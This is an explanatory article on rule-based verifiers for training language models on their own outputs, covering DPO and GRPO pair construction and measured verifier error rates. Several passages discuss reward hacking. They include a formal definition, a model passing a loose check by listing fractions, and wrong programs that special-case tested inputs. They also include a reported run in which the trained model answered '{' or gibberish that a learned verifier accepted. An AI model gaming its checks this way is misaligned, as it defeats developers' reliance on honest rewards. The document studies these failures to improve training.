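# Rule-based automatic verifiers for self-generated training data, and where they break down for open-ended tasks

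## Training a model on its own checked outputs

A language model can supply much of its own training data. A developer samples answers from the model, runs a program that marks each answer as acceptable or not, and trains the model on the results. Self-generated data are outputs used to train the model that produced them or its successor. The program that checks them is a rule-based verifier, a fixed procedure that passes or fails an output without relying on the judgement of a person or a learned model. It might compare a final number with an answer key, run code against tests, or count the words in a reply. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a short program can often distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

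Training a model on its own solutions is attractive because it can produce thousands overnight, while people write them slowly and charge for them. Some of the model's solutions will be wrong, though, and training on those can make it worse. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered programming solutions, and its scores fell on two held-out coding benchmarks. Training on filtered solutions improved the model, though the filter was the model's own judgement, not a rule. They also cite an earlier method that improved code generation without a filter, so training on unfiltered outputs does not always hurt.

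### The loop

The procedure has five steps.

1. Take a prompt, for instance a maths problem with a stored answer.
2. Sample several outputs from the current model. Sampling involves chance, so the outputs differ.
3. Run the verifier on each output.
4. Discard the outputs that fail, or keep them and label them as failures.
5. Train the model so that outputs like the passing ones become more likely. If the failures are still there, training can also make outputs like them less likely.

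The developer then repeats the process with the new model. A model can learn from text it wrote itself because the verifier's verdicts add new information. If a model already solves a problem in three out of sixteen tries, training on those three successes makes it produce that kind of solution more often.

### What the check can get wrong

Suppose the prompt is "What is 16 divided by 64?" and the reference answer, which the verifier compares outputs against, is 1/4. The verifier passes an output only if the text after "Answer:" is exactly "1/4". The model produces eight outputs. Four divide the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 and answer 1/4. Two do the long division correctly and answer 0.25. One writes 16/64, strikes out the two sixes, and answers 1/4. The last divides 64 by 16 and answers 4.

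The intended criterion is what the designer wants an output to satisfy, which may differ from what the check tests. If the designer wants a correct answer and sound working, the two outputs that end in 0.25 are false negatives, because they meet the criterion but fail the check. The output with the struck-out sixes is a false positive, because it passes the check but its working is unsound. The same method would turn 13/39 into 1/9, when the true value is 1/3. Precision is the share of passed outputs that meet the criterion, here four out of five, or 80%. Recall is the share of outputs meeting the criterion that pass, here four out of six, or 67%.

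These figures depend on what the designer wanted. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that judging only the final answer is already a choice. A designer who cares only about the number would count the struck-out sixes as a success, and precision would rise to 100% with no change to the program. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) similarly notes that a verifiable reward is exact "with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent", where predicates are the conditions that the program tests. The paper trained software agents under a gate that refused actions against policy. In 71 training runs, the agent completed its task but the gate recorded a rule violation. In 26 of those runs, the gate had refused a legitimate action.

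Training also pushes the model towards whatever the verifier passes, including wrong answers. If a looser verifier searched the whole output for "1/4" instead of reading the answer line, a model could pass by listing every fraction with a small denominator, and training would make such lists more common. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better by the intended criterion. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance by the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over all possible randomised policies, two rewards that are not equivalent can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. A rule may still work well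 for a particular task and model, but there is little reason to expect a general guarantee.

### Two ways to train on the verdicts

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair contains two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. DPO uses a single simple loss to make the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

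Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of outputs for one prompt and scores each against the others. If output $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, and the rewards of the whole group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, that output receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely.

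The division problem shows how a verifier's mistakes affect training. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, five passes among the eight outputs give a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. Each passing output then gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each failing one about −1.29. Training therefore reinforces the output with the struck-out sixes as strongly as the four sound solutions, and discourages the two correct answers of 0.25 as strongly as the output that divided the wrong way round. Had all eight passed or all eight failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a correct verifier.

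### Other ways to grade an output

People, learned reward models and LLM judges can also grade outputs, in place of a program. A person can label outputs without a rule, but this is slow and expensive. A learned reward model is a neural network trained on preference data, usually people's choices between pairs of outputs, to give higher scores to the kind of output people chose. Training a language model to produce outputs that score higher is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common version for open-ended tasks, where the judge assesses a response on each criterion of a rubric (a list of separate requirements) and a formula combines the results into one score.

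A verifier can use a reference answer without being rule-based. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) counts among verifiers a language model that decides whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. That model works from a stored answer, but its verdict comes from learned weights, so it can make mistakes that don't come from any written rule.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives three reasons to prefer a program for checking outputs. A program returns the same score every time and uses almost no compute. It is harder to fool than a learned scorer, which is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. And because the reward is a known computation, a developer can work out what behaviour it encourages. A program can still be fooled, however, as it would be by the list of fractions above. *From Accuracy to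 Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based and model-based verifiers in mathematics. Rule-based verifiers often rejected correct answers, and did so more as the trained models grew stronger. Model-based verifiers were more accurate on fixed sets of outputs but easier to hack during training. Rule-based verification only works for tasks that a program can check, and *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't one.

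### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

The loop took its present form for language models in *STaR*, in which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, write step-by-step rationales for questions with known answers. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated. They did not check the steps, assuming that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. This gave the model nothing to learn from on problems it never solved, so for those they supplied the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale that led to it, and removed the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with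 Large Language Models* (2023) used rejection sampling fine-tuning, collecting several different correct solution paths for each problem to give the model more variety to learn from. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a few rounds of filtering and fine-tuning on Google's PaLM 2 models, which then did significantly better on maths and code than with human-written data alone.

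Reinforcement learning then became the main way to use the results of these checks. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that uses a check's result as the reward. It kept the RLHF set-up but replaced the reward model with a function that gave a reward of 10 for a verifiably correct output and 0 otherwise. The training used roughly 30,000 prompts from two maths datasets and a set of instructions with checkable constraints. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

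DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), improved much more. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO and two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer or passing code and one for the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it remained weak at writing and open-domain question answering. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added learned reward models for general prompts. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that longer training against them may lead to reward hacking. According to Gupta and Joshi, RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses the older method, STaR, as its main iterative baseline and notes that it often harms calibration, the match between a model's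 confidence and how often it is right.

### SkillWeave's checks, domain by domain

Most of the work above stays within one or two domains. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote checks for five in *Skill Weaving*. Their system, SkillWeave, specialises one base model separately for each domain and compresses the resulting weight changes into small add-ons that share a backbone. It trains only on self-generated outputs, which come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the main experiments. For each prompt, the team samples 64 candidates and sorts outputs into "helpful" and "harmful" sets, where "harmful" mostly means that an output failed its check. They then train with an online form of DPO, which draws fresh samples during training.

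Mathematics has the simplest check. A pattern-matching script extracts the model's final number, and the answer counts as helpful only if that number exactly matches the stored solution. For programming, the system runs the generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. The code must pass every test, and its output must match that of the reference solution. The system also catches exceptions and infinite loops. Agent tasks, in which the model operates software such as a database or a web shop, are checked by the official rules of existing benchmarks. For example, a database query passes only if it returns the expected result.

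The rules for reasoning tasks are vaguer. They combine answer correctness with heuristic filters that reject very short or very wordy answers and favour "logically structured completions" that are sufficiently diverse and specific. The paper gives no procedure for measuring logical structure or specificity. Its main text also lists logical contradictions among the failures the rules catch, but the detailed list of filters contains no test for them.

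The team checks dialogue outputs in two ways. Structural rules check explicit constraints in the prompt, such as using the keyword "AI" at least three times, and similar rules cover length, repetition, banned words and paragraph structure. For loosely defined or open-ended instructions, two publicly available reward models score each output on overall quality, helpfulness and harmlessness. To keep the data balanced and avoid preference bias, the team then drops outputs whose average score falls in the bottom or top tenth, which means the outputs the reward models rated highest are also excluded from training. The paper calls both procedures rule-based verification, but the second isn't strictly rule-based, because its scores come from learned models.

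The paper gives some idea of how much the checks help by comparing its self-improvement method with self-rewarding, in which the model grades its own outputs, while keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. With self-rewarding, the score fell from 62.5 to 54.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 75.0 to 70.3 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Scores fell less on the dialogue benchmarks, from 52.8 to 50.8 on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers to general instructions, and from 79.1 to 78.8 on IFEval. The larger drops on MATH and HumanEval suggest that the checks helped most where an answer key or a test suite existed. IFEval is weak evidence against this, because it had the smallest drop even though a program can verify its constraints.

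Shi and colleagues write that rule-based verification suits structured tasks such as code and maths but becomes challenging in creative writing or abstract conversation, "where no clear correctness criteria exist". They say they tested mainly on established benchmarks with clear boundaries between domains, and that more open-ended settings need further investigation. None of their benchmarks covers creative writing, so the paper does not measure how badly rules would perform there. When the instructions became too loose for rules, the team turned to reward models.

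## Turning pass or fail into preference pairs

SkillWeave's checks sort the outputs for each prompt into passes and failures, but DPO trains on pairs. The usual way to make a pair is to take one output from each set and label the passing one as chosen. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) showed that this could work well for reasoning problems, where earlier preference training had brought little improvement.

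### Building the pairs

The team started with Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every problem. A program put the solutions whose final answer exactly matched the stored one in a winning set and the rest in a losing set. It then paired winners with losers in order, going back to the start of a set whenever it reached the end, until it had 10 pairs for the problem.

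When none of the 30 solutions to a problem was correct, the team added the dataset's human-written solution to the winning set. They dropped problems with no incorrect solution. Each round produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, and the model trained on those pairs generated the solutions for the next round.

Each pair contributes the loss

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-z}\right) - \alpha\,\frac{\log M_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|},$$

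where

$$z = \beta\left[\log\frac{M_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{M_t(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{M_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{M_t(y^- \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y^+$ is the chosen solution and $y^-$ is the rejected one. Both include the reasoning and the final answer. $M_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $M_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes exactly $y$ when given $x$. $M_t$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a solution has become during the round.

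The margin $z$ is positive if the chosen solution has become more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$, which the team set to 0.1, controls how strongly changes in the probabilities affect the margin. The first term of $L$ is the ordinary DPO loss, which gets smaller as $z$ grows. The second term, an addition to DPO, gets smaller as the chosen solution becomes more likely, whatever happens to the rejected one. Here $|y^+|$ is the length of the chosen solution in tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes, and $\alpha$, which the team set to 1, is the term's weight.

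The extra term matters because the DPO loss alone depends only on how the chosen solution's log-probability changes relative to the rejected one's. At the start of a round $z$ is 0 and the DPO loss is about 0.69. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen solution by 5 and that of the rejected one by 20. Then $z$ is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 and the loss falls to about 0.20, even though the correct solution has become less likely. The lost probability has gone to outputs in neither set, which might be worse than both. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues found that the chosen solutions became less likely during training with plain DPO but more likely with the extra term.

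Accuracy on the GSM8K test problems rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over four rounds of the new method. After one round, the new method reached 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs and 65.2% for STaR, which here meant fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions also made the rejected ones more likely, and the team suggests that this is why training needs the rejected solutions too.

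Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. The second round added 4.9 points, the third 3.1 and the fourth 0.5. New samples helped more than extra pairs from old ones. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8% accuracy, while a second round with new samples gave 78.0%. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 20.8% over three rounds, while plain DPO stayed at 12.4%.

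### Pair training in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later interest in this approach comes from the heavy computation that reinforcement learning requires. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason for seeking alternatives. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested how often the model has to write new outputs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, checked its answers with the open-source program Math-Verify, and randomly drew one passing and one failing output for each prompt.

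The untrained model scored 47.4% on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems. DPO on outputs the model had written before training raised this to 53.7%. When the model in training supplied new outputs at every step, DPO reached 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%. DPO did just as well, at 58.9%, with outputs from a model updated only once every 100 steps. The last three scores are too close to rank, since each has a standard error of more than a point. All the experiments used the same starting model, so the result may not carry over to others.

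Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding the likelihood term and found no benefit. They explain that the chosen outputs did not become much less likely in their runs, so the term had little to correct. The term's value therefore seems to depend on the training set-up, and developers can check whether they need it by tracking the probability of the chosen outputs.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models on logical reasoning that a solver program can check, using either DPO on preference pairs or supervised fine-tuning. Both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. DPO solved only 25 that fine-tuning did not, and fine-tuning solved 8 that DPO did not. DPO improved reliability more consistently. At 27 billion parameters, for instance, it raised the rate of verified correct results by 4.6 percentage points over fine-tuning.

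For agents, a single verdict on a long task is a crude label, because most of the steps in a failed attempt may have been fine. *What Broke & Why* recommends building pairs from single steps. A checker passes or fails every action, and the developer looks for two attempts that reached the same web page and then diverged. If the goal was to set a task's priority to High, the action that set it to High is chosen and the one that set it to Low is rejected. Everything before that action is the same in both attempts, so the pair doesn't penalise the earlier steps.

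### What pass or fail leaves out

A pass-or-fail label does not rank the passing outputs against each other, or the failing ones. In the division problem from the previous section, the output with the struck-out sixes passed, so it would be as likely to become the chosen response in a pair as any sound solution that also passed.

Ranking responses more finely requires a judgement that a pass-or-fail check doesn't provide. *LoV3D* (2026), a system that writes assessments of brain scans, gives each of four candidate responses a graded score and pairs the best with the worst. If the best scores too low, it uses the reference response instead. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) pairs correct solutions with each other. It rewrites several of them into one compact version, then uses that as the chosen output and the originals as rejected ones.

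A prompt yields no pair if every output passes or every output fails. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their maths prompts in each batch for this reason. The problem can get worse as the model improves. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pang and colleagues got about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model was getting fewer questions wrong. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more varied, to try to get enough wrong answers in later rounds.

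Sampling more outputs per prompt helps with hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that eight independent attempts all fail is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. With 30 attempts, the chance drops to about 21%.

### The same labels in GRPO

GRPO doesn't build pairs, but it makes much the same comparison. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the update exactly for pass-or-fail rewards. If $k$ of the $G$ outputs in a group pass, the update is

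$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\left(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\right).$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in which to change the model's weights to make a passing output more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average for the failing outputs. The update moves the model towards the passing outputs and away from the failing ones. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the outputs all pass or all fail, which is also when DPO gets no pair. Bay and Yearick calculated from the solve rates of about 216,000 maths problems that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight outputs.

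The DPO loss gradient for a single pair also points from the rejected output towards the chosen one. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that with pass-or-fail rewards, and without the clipping that normally limits GRPO's updates, GRPO and DPO differ only in the positive weights they give to such comparisons. GRPO's weight depends on how evenly the group splits between passes and failures, while DPO's is $\beta/(1+e^z)$, which becomes small once the chosen output is well ahead.

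If the model learns mainly from the contrast between passing and failing outputs, a few outputs per prompt should be enough. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, ran GRPO with two outputs per prompt and kept 98.1% of the performance they got with 16, in 21% of the training time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this works best when the model passes between 30% and 70% of the time, since two attempts at a very hard problem will usually both fail. Adding more pairs doesn't seem to help much either. When Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct output with every incorrect one, the results were almost the same as with a single random pair.

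### When the check is wrong

So far the labels have been correct. With an imperfect check, some pairs compare two right outputs, some compare two wrong ones, and some rank a wrong output above a right one. The division problem has all three kinds. Its five passes and three failures can form 15 pairs, of which only four rank a sound solution above an unsound one. Eight rank one sound solution above another. The remaining three rank the solution that strikes out the sixes above a failure, which is the answer of 4 in one pair and a correct 0.25 in the other two.

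The frequency of each kind depends on three numbers: the check's recall, its false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that pass) and the share of outputs that are right. Suppose the recall is 0.86, the average that *From Accuracy to Robustness* measured for rule-based maths verifiers, and the false-positive rate is 0.01. Suppose also that every right output has the same chance of failing and every wrong one the same chance of passing.

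If 600 of 1,000 outputs are right, the check passes 516 of them (600 × 0.86) and fails 84. Of the 400 wrong outputs, it passes 4 (400 × 0.01) and fails 396. The chosen outputs come from the 520 that passed, and fewer than 1% of those are wrong. The rejected outputs come from the 480 that failed, and 84 of those, or 17.5%, are right.

If the model improves until 900 of the 1,000 outputs are right, the same check fails 900 × 0.14 = 126 right outputs and 100 × 0.99 = 99 wrong ones, so 56% of the 225 rejected outputs are right. The check's error rates haven't changed, but the model now produces so few wrong outputs that the check's incorrect rejections outnumber them.

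A weak set of programming tests has the opposite problem. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs are correct, and the tests have a recall of 0.99 but also pass 15% of wrong programs. They pass 297 correct programs and 700 × 0.15 = 105 wrong ones, so 105 of the 402 chosen programs, or 26%, are wrong. Only three of the 598 rejected programs are correct.

If the developer draws the chosen and rejected outputs at random from the two sets, the pairs divide as follows.

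| Check | Share of outputs that are right | Right over wrong | Right over right | Wrong over wrong | Wrong over right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict answer check | 60% | 81.9% | 17.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Strict answer check | 90% | 43.9% | 55.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Leaky test | 30% | 73.5% | 0.4% | 26.0% | 0.1% |

A right-over-right pair contains no information about correctness. If the check fails correct answers at random, the effects of these pairs largely cancel out, and the main harm is wasted training. But if the check always fails answers written as decimals, every pair of this kind teaches the model to avoid decimals. That may be harmless, but the model can also learn to avoid a valid solution method in the same way if the method tends to produce answers in an unusual form.

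The effects of wrong-over-wrong pairs also cancel out under plain DPO if the errors are random. These pairs do more harm when the loss includes the likelihood term of Pang and colleagues, which directly raises the probability of the chosen output and so trains the model to reproduce a wrong solution. If the wrong programs that pass share a feature, such as special handling of the tested inputs, even plain DPO will make that feature more likely.

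A wrong-over-right pair, which ranks a wrong solution above a right one, trains the model to do the reverse of what the designer wants. These pairs are rare in all three cases, but DPO can give them extra weight. Once training on other pairs has made the model favour right solutions, $z$ is negative for a wrong-over-right pair, so its weight $\beta/(1+e^z)$ is larger than it was at the start of training.

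The useful signal that remains is easy to calculate. If a share $a$ of chosen outputs is wrong and a share $b$ of rejected outputs is right, the share of pairs that prefer right to wrong exceeds the share that prefer wrong to right by

$$(1-a)(1-b) - ab = 1 - a - b.$$

This comes to 82% for the strict check at 60% right, 44% at 90% right, and 73% for the leaky test. Under the same assumption, the average difference between passing and failing outputs in GRPO shrinks by the same factor. Random errors therefore weaken the training signal without reversing it, as long as right outputs are more likely to pass than wrong ones. *TinyV* (2025) warns that false negatives can both slow learning and mislead it. The danger of misleading it is greater when the assumption fails, as it does whenever a check rejects a particular way of writing the answer.

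### When to leave a pair out

A developer can discard doubtful pairs instead of training on them. The calculation above roughly shows when to do this, although the developer sees only how many outputs pass, not how many are right. With the strict check, more than half of the rejected outputs are right when the pass rate is above about 75%. On such prompts it may be better to ignore the failures and fine-tune on the passing outputs alone, as STaR does. With the leaky test, more than half of the chosen outputs are wrong when the pass rate is below about 26%, so it is worth checking the passing outputs again.

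A "fail" is also doubtful when a script finds no final answer, or when the test software crashes for reasons unrelated to the submitted code, because it doesn't show whether the solution was right. Leaving these outputs out is safer, unless the prompt asked for a particular format and the designer wants to penalise outputs that don't follow it. A rule-based labeller can also list in advance the cases that none of its rules cover, as the one in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) does.

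Graded scores make doubtful pairs easier to spot, because a small gap between two outputs' scores suggests that the preference may be unreliable. A pass-or-fail check doesn't provide this information. In the data from *TUR-DPO* (2026), which combined automatic checks with an LLM judge, human agreement was 0.72 for pairs with a small gap and 0.90 for pairs with a large one. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) sets minimum thresholds when it builds pairs from an unreliable checker of factual claims.

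Some filters select for difficulty instead, and these can make label errors worse. *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept only the pairs where the model in training was more confident in the rejected answer than in the chosen one, to focus training on the model's mistakes. A stronger model wrote both answers, one with a deliberate error, so the labels did not depend on a pass-or-fail check. If they had, the filter would also have kept pairs where the model was right and the check was wrong.

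Dropping the prompts that the model nearly always passes also has a drawback. A larger share of the remaining pairs then comes from hard problems, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that rule-based verifiers miss more correct answers on harder datasets.

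## Matching a final answer against a reference

Rule-based maths verifiers miss correct answers because they work on text, and there are many ways to write the same value. Most of them extract the final answer from the model's output, rewrite it in a standard form, then compare the result with the reference answer, and each step can go wrong.

### From output to verdict

Extraction depends on the model marking its final answer as instructed. The model must put the answer after a fixed phrase such as "Answer:" or inside a box drawn with a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use for formulas. The verifier looks for that marker and takes the text after or inside it. If the marker is missing, the verifier has nothing to compare with the reference, and the output usually fails even if the answer is right.

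The next step, normalisation, removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces, dollar signs around a formula or a full stop at the end. It can also remove too much. For example, deleting commas correctly turns 1,000 into 1000, but it also turns the list 1,2 into 12.

The program then compares the two answers. The simplest way is to check whether they are the same string of characters. It can also convert both to numbers, and pass the answer $a$ if it is close enough to the reference $r$:

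$$|a - r| \le \tau\,|r|.$$

Here $\tau$ is the relative tolerance, the largest error allowed as a fraction of the reference. A third way is to subtract one answer from the other with an algebra program such as SymPy and simplify the result. If it is zero, the answers are equal. This also works for answers that contain variables, such as $x(x+1)$ and $x^2+x$. Some verifiers try all three comparisons in turn and stop at the first match.

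Suppose the reference is 1/2, and four outputs end in 1/2, 0.5, 12/24 and "0.5.", where the full stop ends the model's sentence. Without normalisation, the comparisons give these results.

| Extracted text | Same string? | Same number? | Same by algebra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12/24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5. | No | Unreadable | Unreadable |

String comparison alone would reject three of the four answers. Numerical comparison also accepts 0.5 and 12/24, if the program can do the division. The last answer fails every comparison because the program treats the full stop as a second decimal point and can't parse the answer as a number. It would have passed if normalisation had removed the full stop. Whether 12/24 should pass depends on the intended criterion, since it should fail if the designer asked for a fraction in lowest terms.

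### What four verifiers accept

Verifiers in common use get details like these wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four configurations on 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic. Xin rewrote each answer in ways that could not change its meaning, such as adding a space, so any rejection was a false negative and nobody needed to judge the answers by hand. Other rewrites changed the meaning, so accepting them was a false positive. The test used 43 kinds of rewrite and produced 307,420 verdicts.

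| Verifier | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| String, number and algebra in turn | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The string normaliser's high score doesn't make it the best choice. Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the string normaliser wasn't penalised for rejecting all 2,062 unreduced fractions. Without the synthetic answers, it also fell slightly behind the verifier that tries all three comparisons, and the gap between the best and worst verifiers narrowed from 41 points to 31.

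The four configurations handled unreduced fractions such as 12/24 differently. Math-Verify accepted all of them in its default setting and rejected all of them in its plain-expression setting. The string normaliser also rejected them all. The three-comparison verifier couldn't parse any of them and returned no verdict. It never rejected an equivalent rewrite that it could parse, so all its false negatives were crashes.

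Changes to spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default Math-Verify setting's failures. For example, it accepted a LaTeX fraction for one half but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. The 93.0% partly reflects the audit's design, because about half of the rewrites scored for this setting were of that kind, and real outputs would have a different mix. Even so, the setting failed on 37.2% of the rewrites that changed spaces or punctuation and about 3% of the others. Developers can fix many of these failures by stripping characters such as a trailing full stop, which is easier than improving how the verifier handles algebra.

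The audit also found a false positive that depends on the size of the answer. The three-comparison verifier used a relative tolerance of 0.0001, which allows an error of 1 when the reference is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was smaller than that and accepted every one otherwise, such as 10,001 for 10,000. The other three configurations rejected all off-by-one answers. A relative tolerance makes sense for a measurement but not for a count, so a safer rule would require an exact match whenever the question asks for a whole number.

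The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so a model's published benchmark score could also be quite different depending on a setting that papers rarely report. However, Xin did not train any models, and the audit can't show how often models write their answers in the forms that cause trouble.

### How many right answers fail in practice

*From Accuracy to Robustness* measured this on real outputs. The researchers took 1,000 problems from each of four maths datasets and collected two answers per problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled which answers matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with human annotators'. On answers from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, all three rule-based verifiers had a precision of about 99% or higher on every dataset.

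Recall varied more. The simplest verifier, which mainly compares strings, averaged 86%, the figure used in the previous section's calculation. The other two, which can parse LaTeX, averaged 92% and 93%. All three did worst on Skywork-OR1, a challenging dataset, with recall between 78% and 88%. On a separate set of general science questions, recall was only 35% to 58%.

According to the paper, recall is lower on stronger models because they solve complex problems that weaker models can't, and the answers to those problems are harder to match. In one example, the reference for a counting problem was the symbol for choosing 4 items from $n$, and the model gave the equivalent formula $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. In another, the reference was $\pi/4$ and the model answered 45°. To accept that answer, a verifier has to treat both values as angles and convert one unit into the other.

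*TinyV* collected 226,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, all of which another rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were right, and a manual review of 200 found one mistake. This percentage is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract loosely describes it as a share of all responses. As the previous section showed, even a verifier with good recall can have many right answers among its rejections if the model is usually right. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as writing an interval as an inequality.

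The same team built a benchmark of 250 problems whose answers are hard to verify. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran three rule-based checkers on 750 responses to these problems and measured recall of 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4%. Precision was still between 96% and 100%. A recall figure is therefore meaningful only together with the dataset it came from.

Outside mathematics, checking an answer against a reference often requires knowledge that isn't in the text of either. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts label answers to about 4,000 questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. The experts treated "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer, and accepted both Latin and everyday names in biology if they were accurate. A developer could add a list of synonyms for each field, but the list would never be complete.

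### Asking a model after the rule rejects

A rule rarely passes a wrong answer, so a developer can accept the answers it passes and have a language model recheck only those it rejects. This takes fewer model calls than grading every answer with a model, and it can recover answers that are equivalent to the reference but that the rule didn't recognise.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* combined Math-Verify with an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. On three of the datasets, recall rose by two to four points while precision stayed at about 99%. On Skywork-OR1, recall rose from 87.7% to 90.3%, but precision fell from 98.8% to 95.4%. The researchers then used the hybrid verifier as the reward in GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rule-based verifier alone and 41.0% before training. The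 hybrid increased training time by 25.7%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model to make it better at checking the answers that the rule had rejected. Its recall on those answers rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, but it worked less well as a reward. To monitor training, the researchers also had GPT-4o grade samples of the outputs as a more trustworthy "oracle". After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, while the oracle's reward later fell steeply. The model in training had learned to answer with a single character such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both. The trained model's best average score was 55.6%, barely above the score from training with the rule alone.

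In a hybrid verifier, the rule's high precision does not prevent this. The rule correctly rejects "{", but every answer it rejects goes to the model, and the model's verdict determines whether that answer is accepted.

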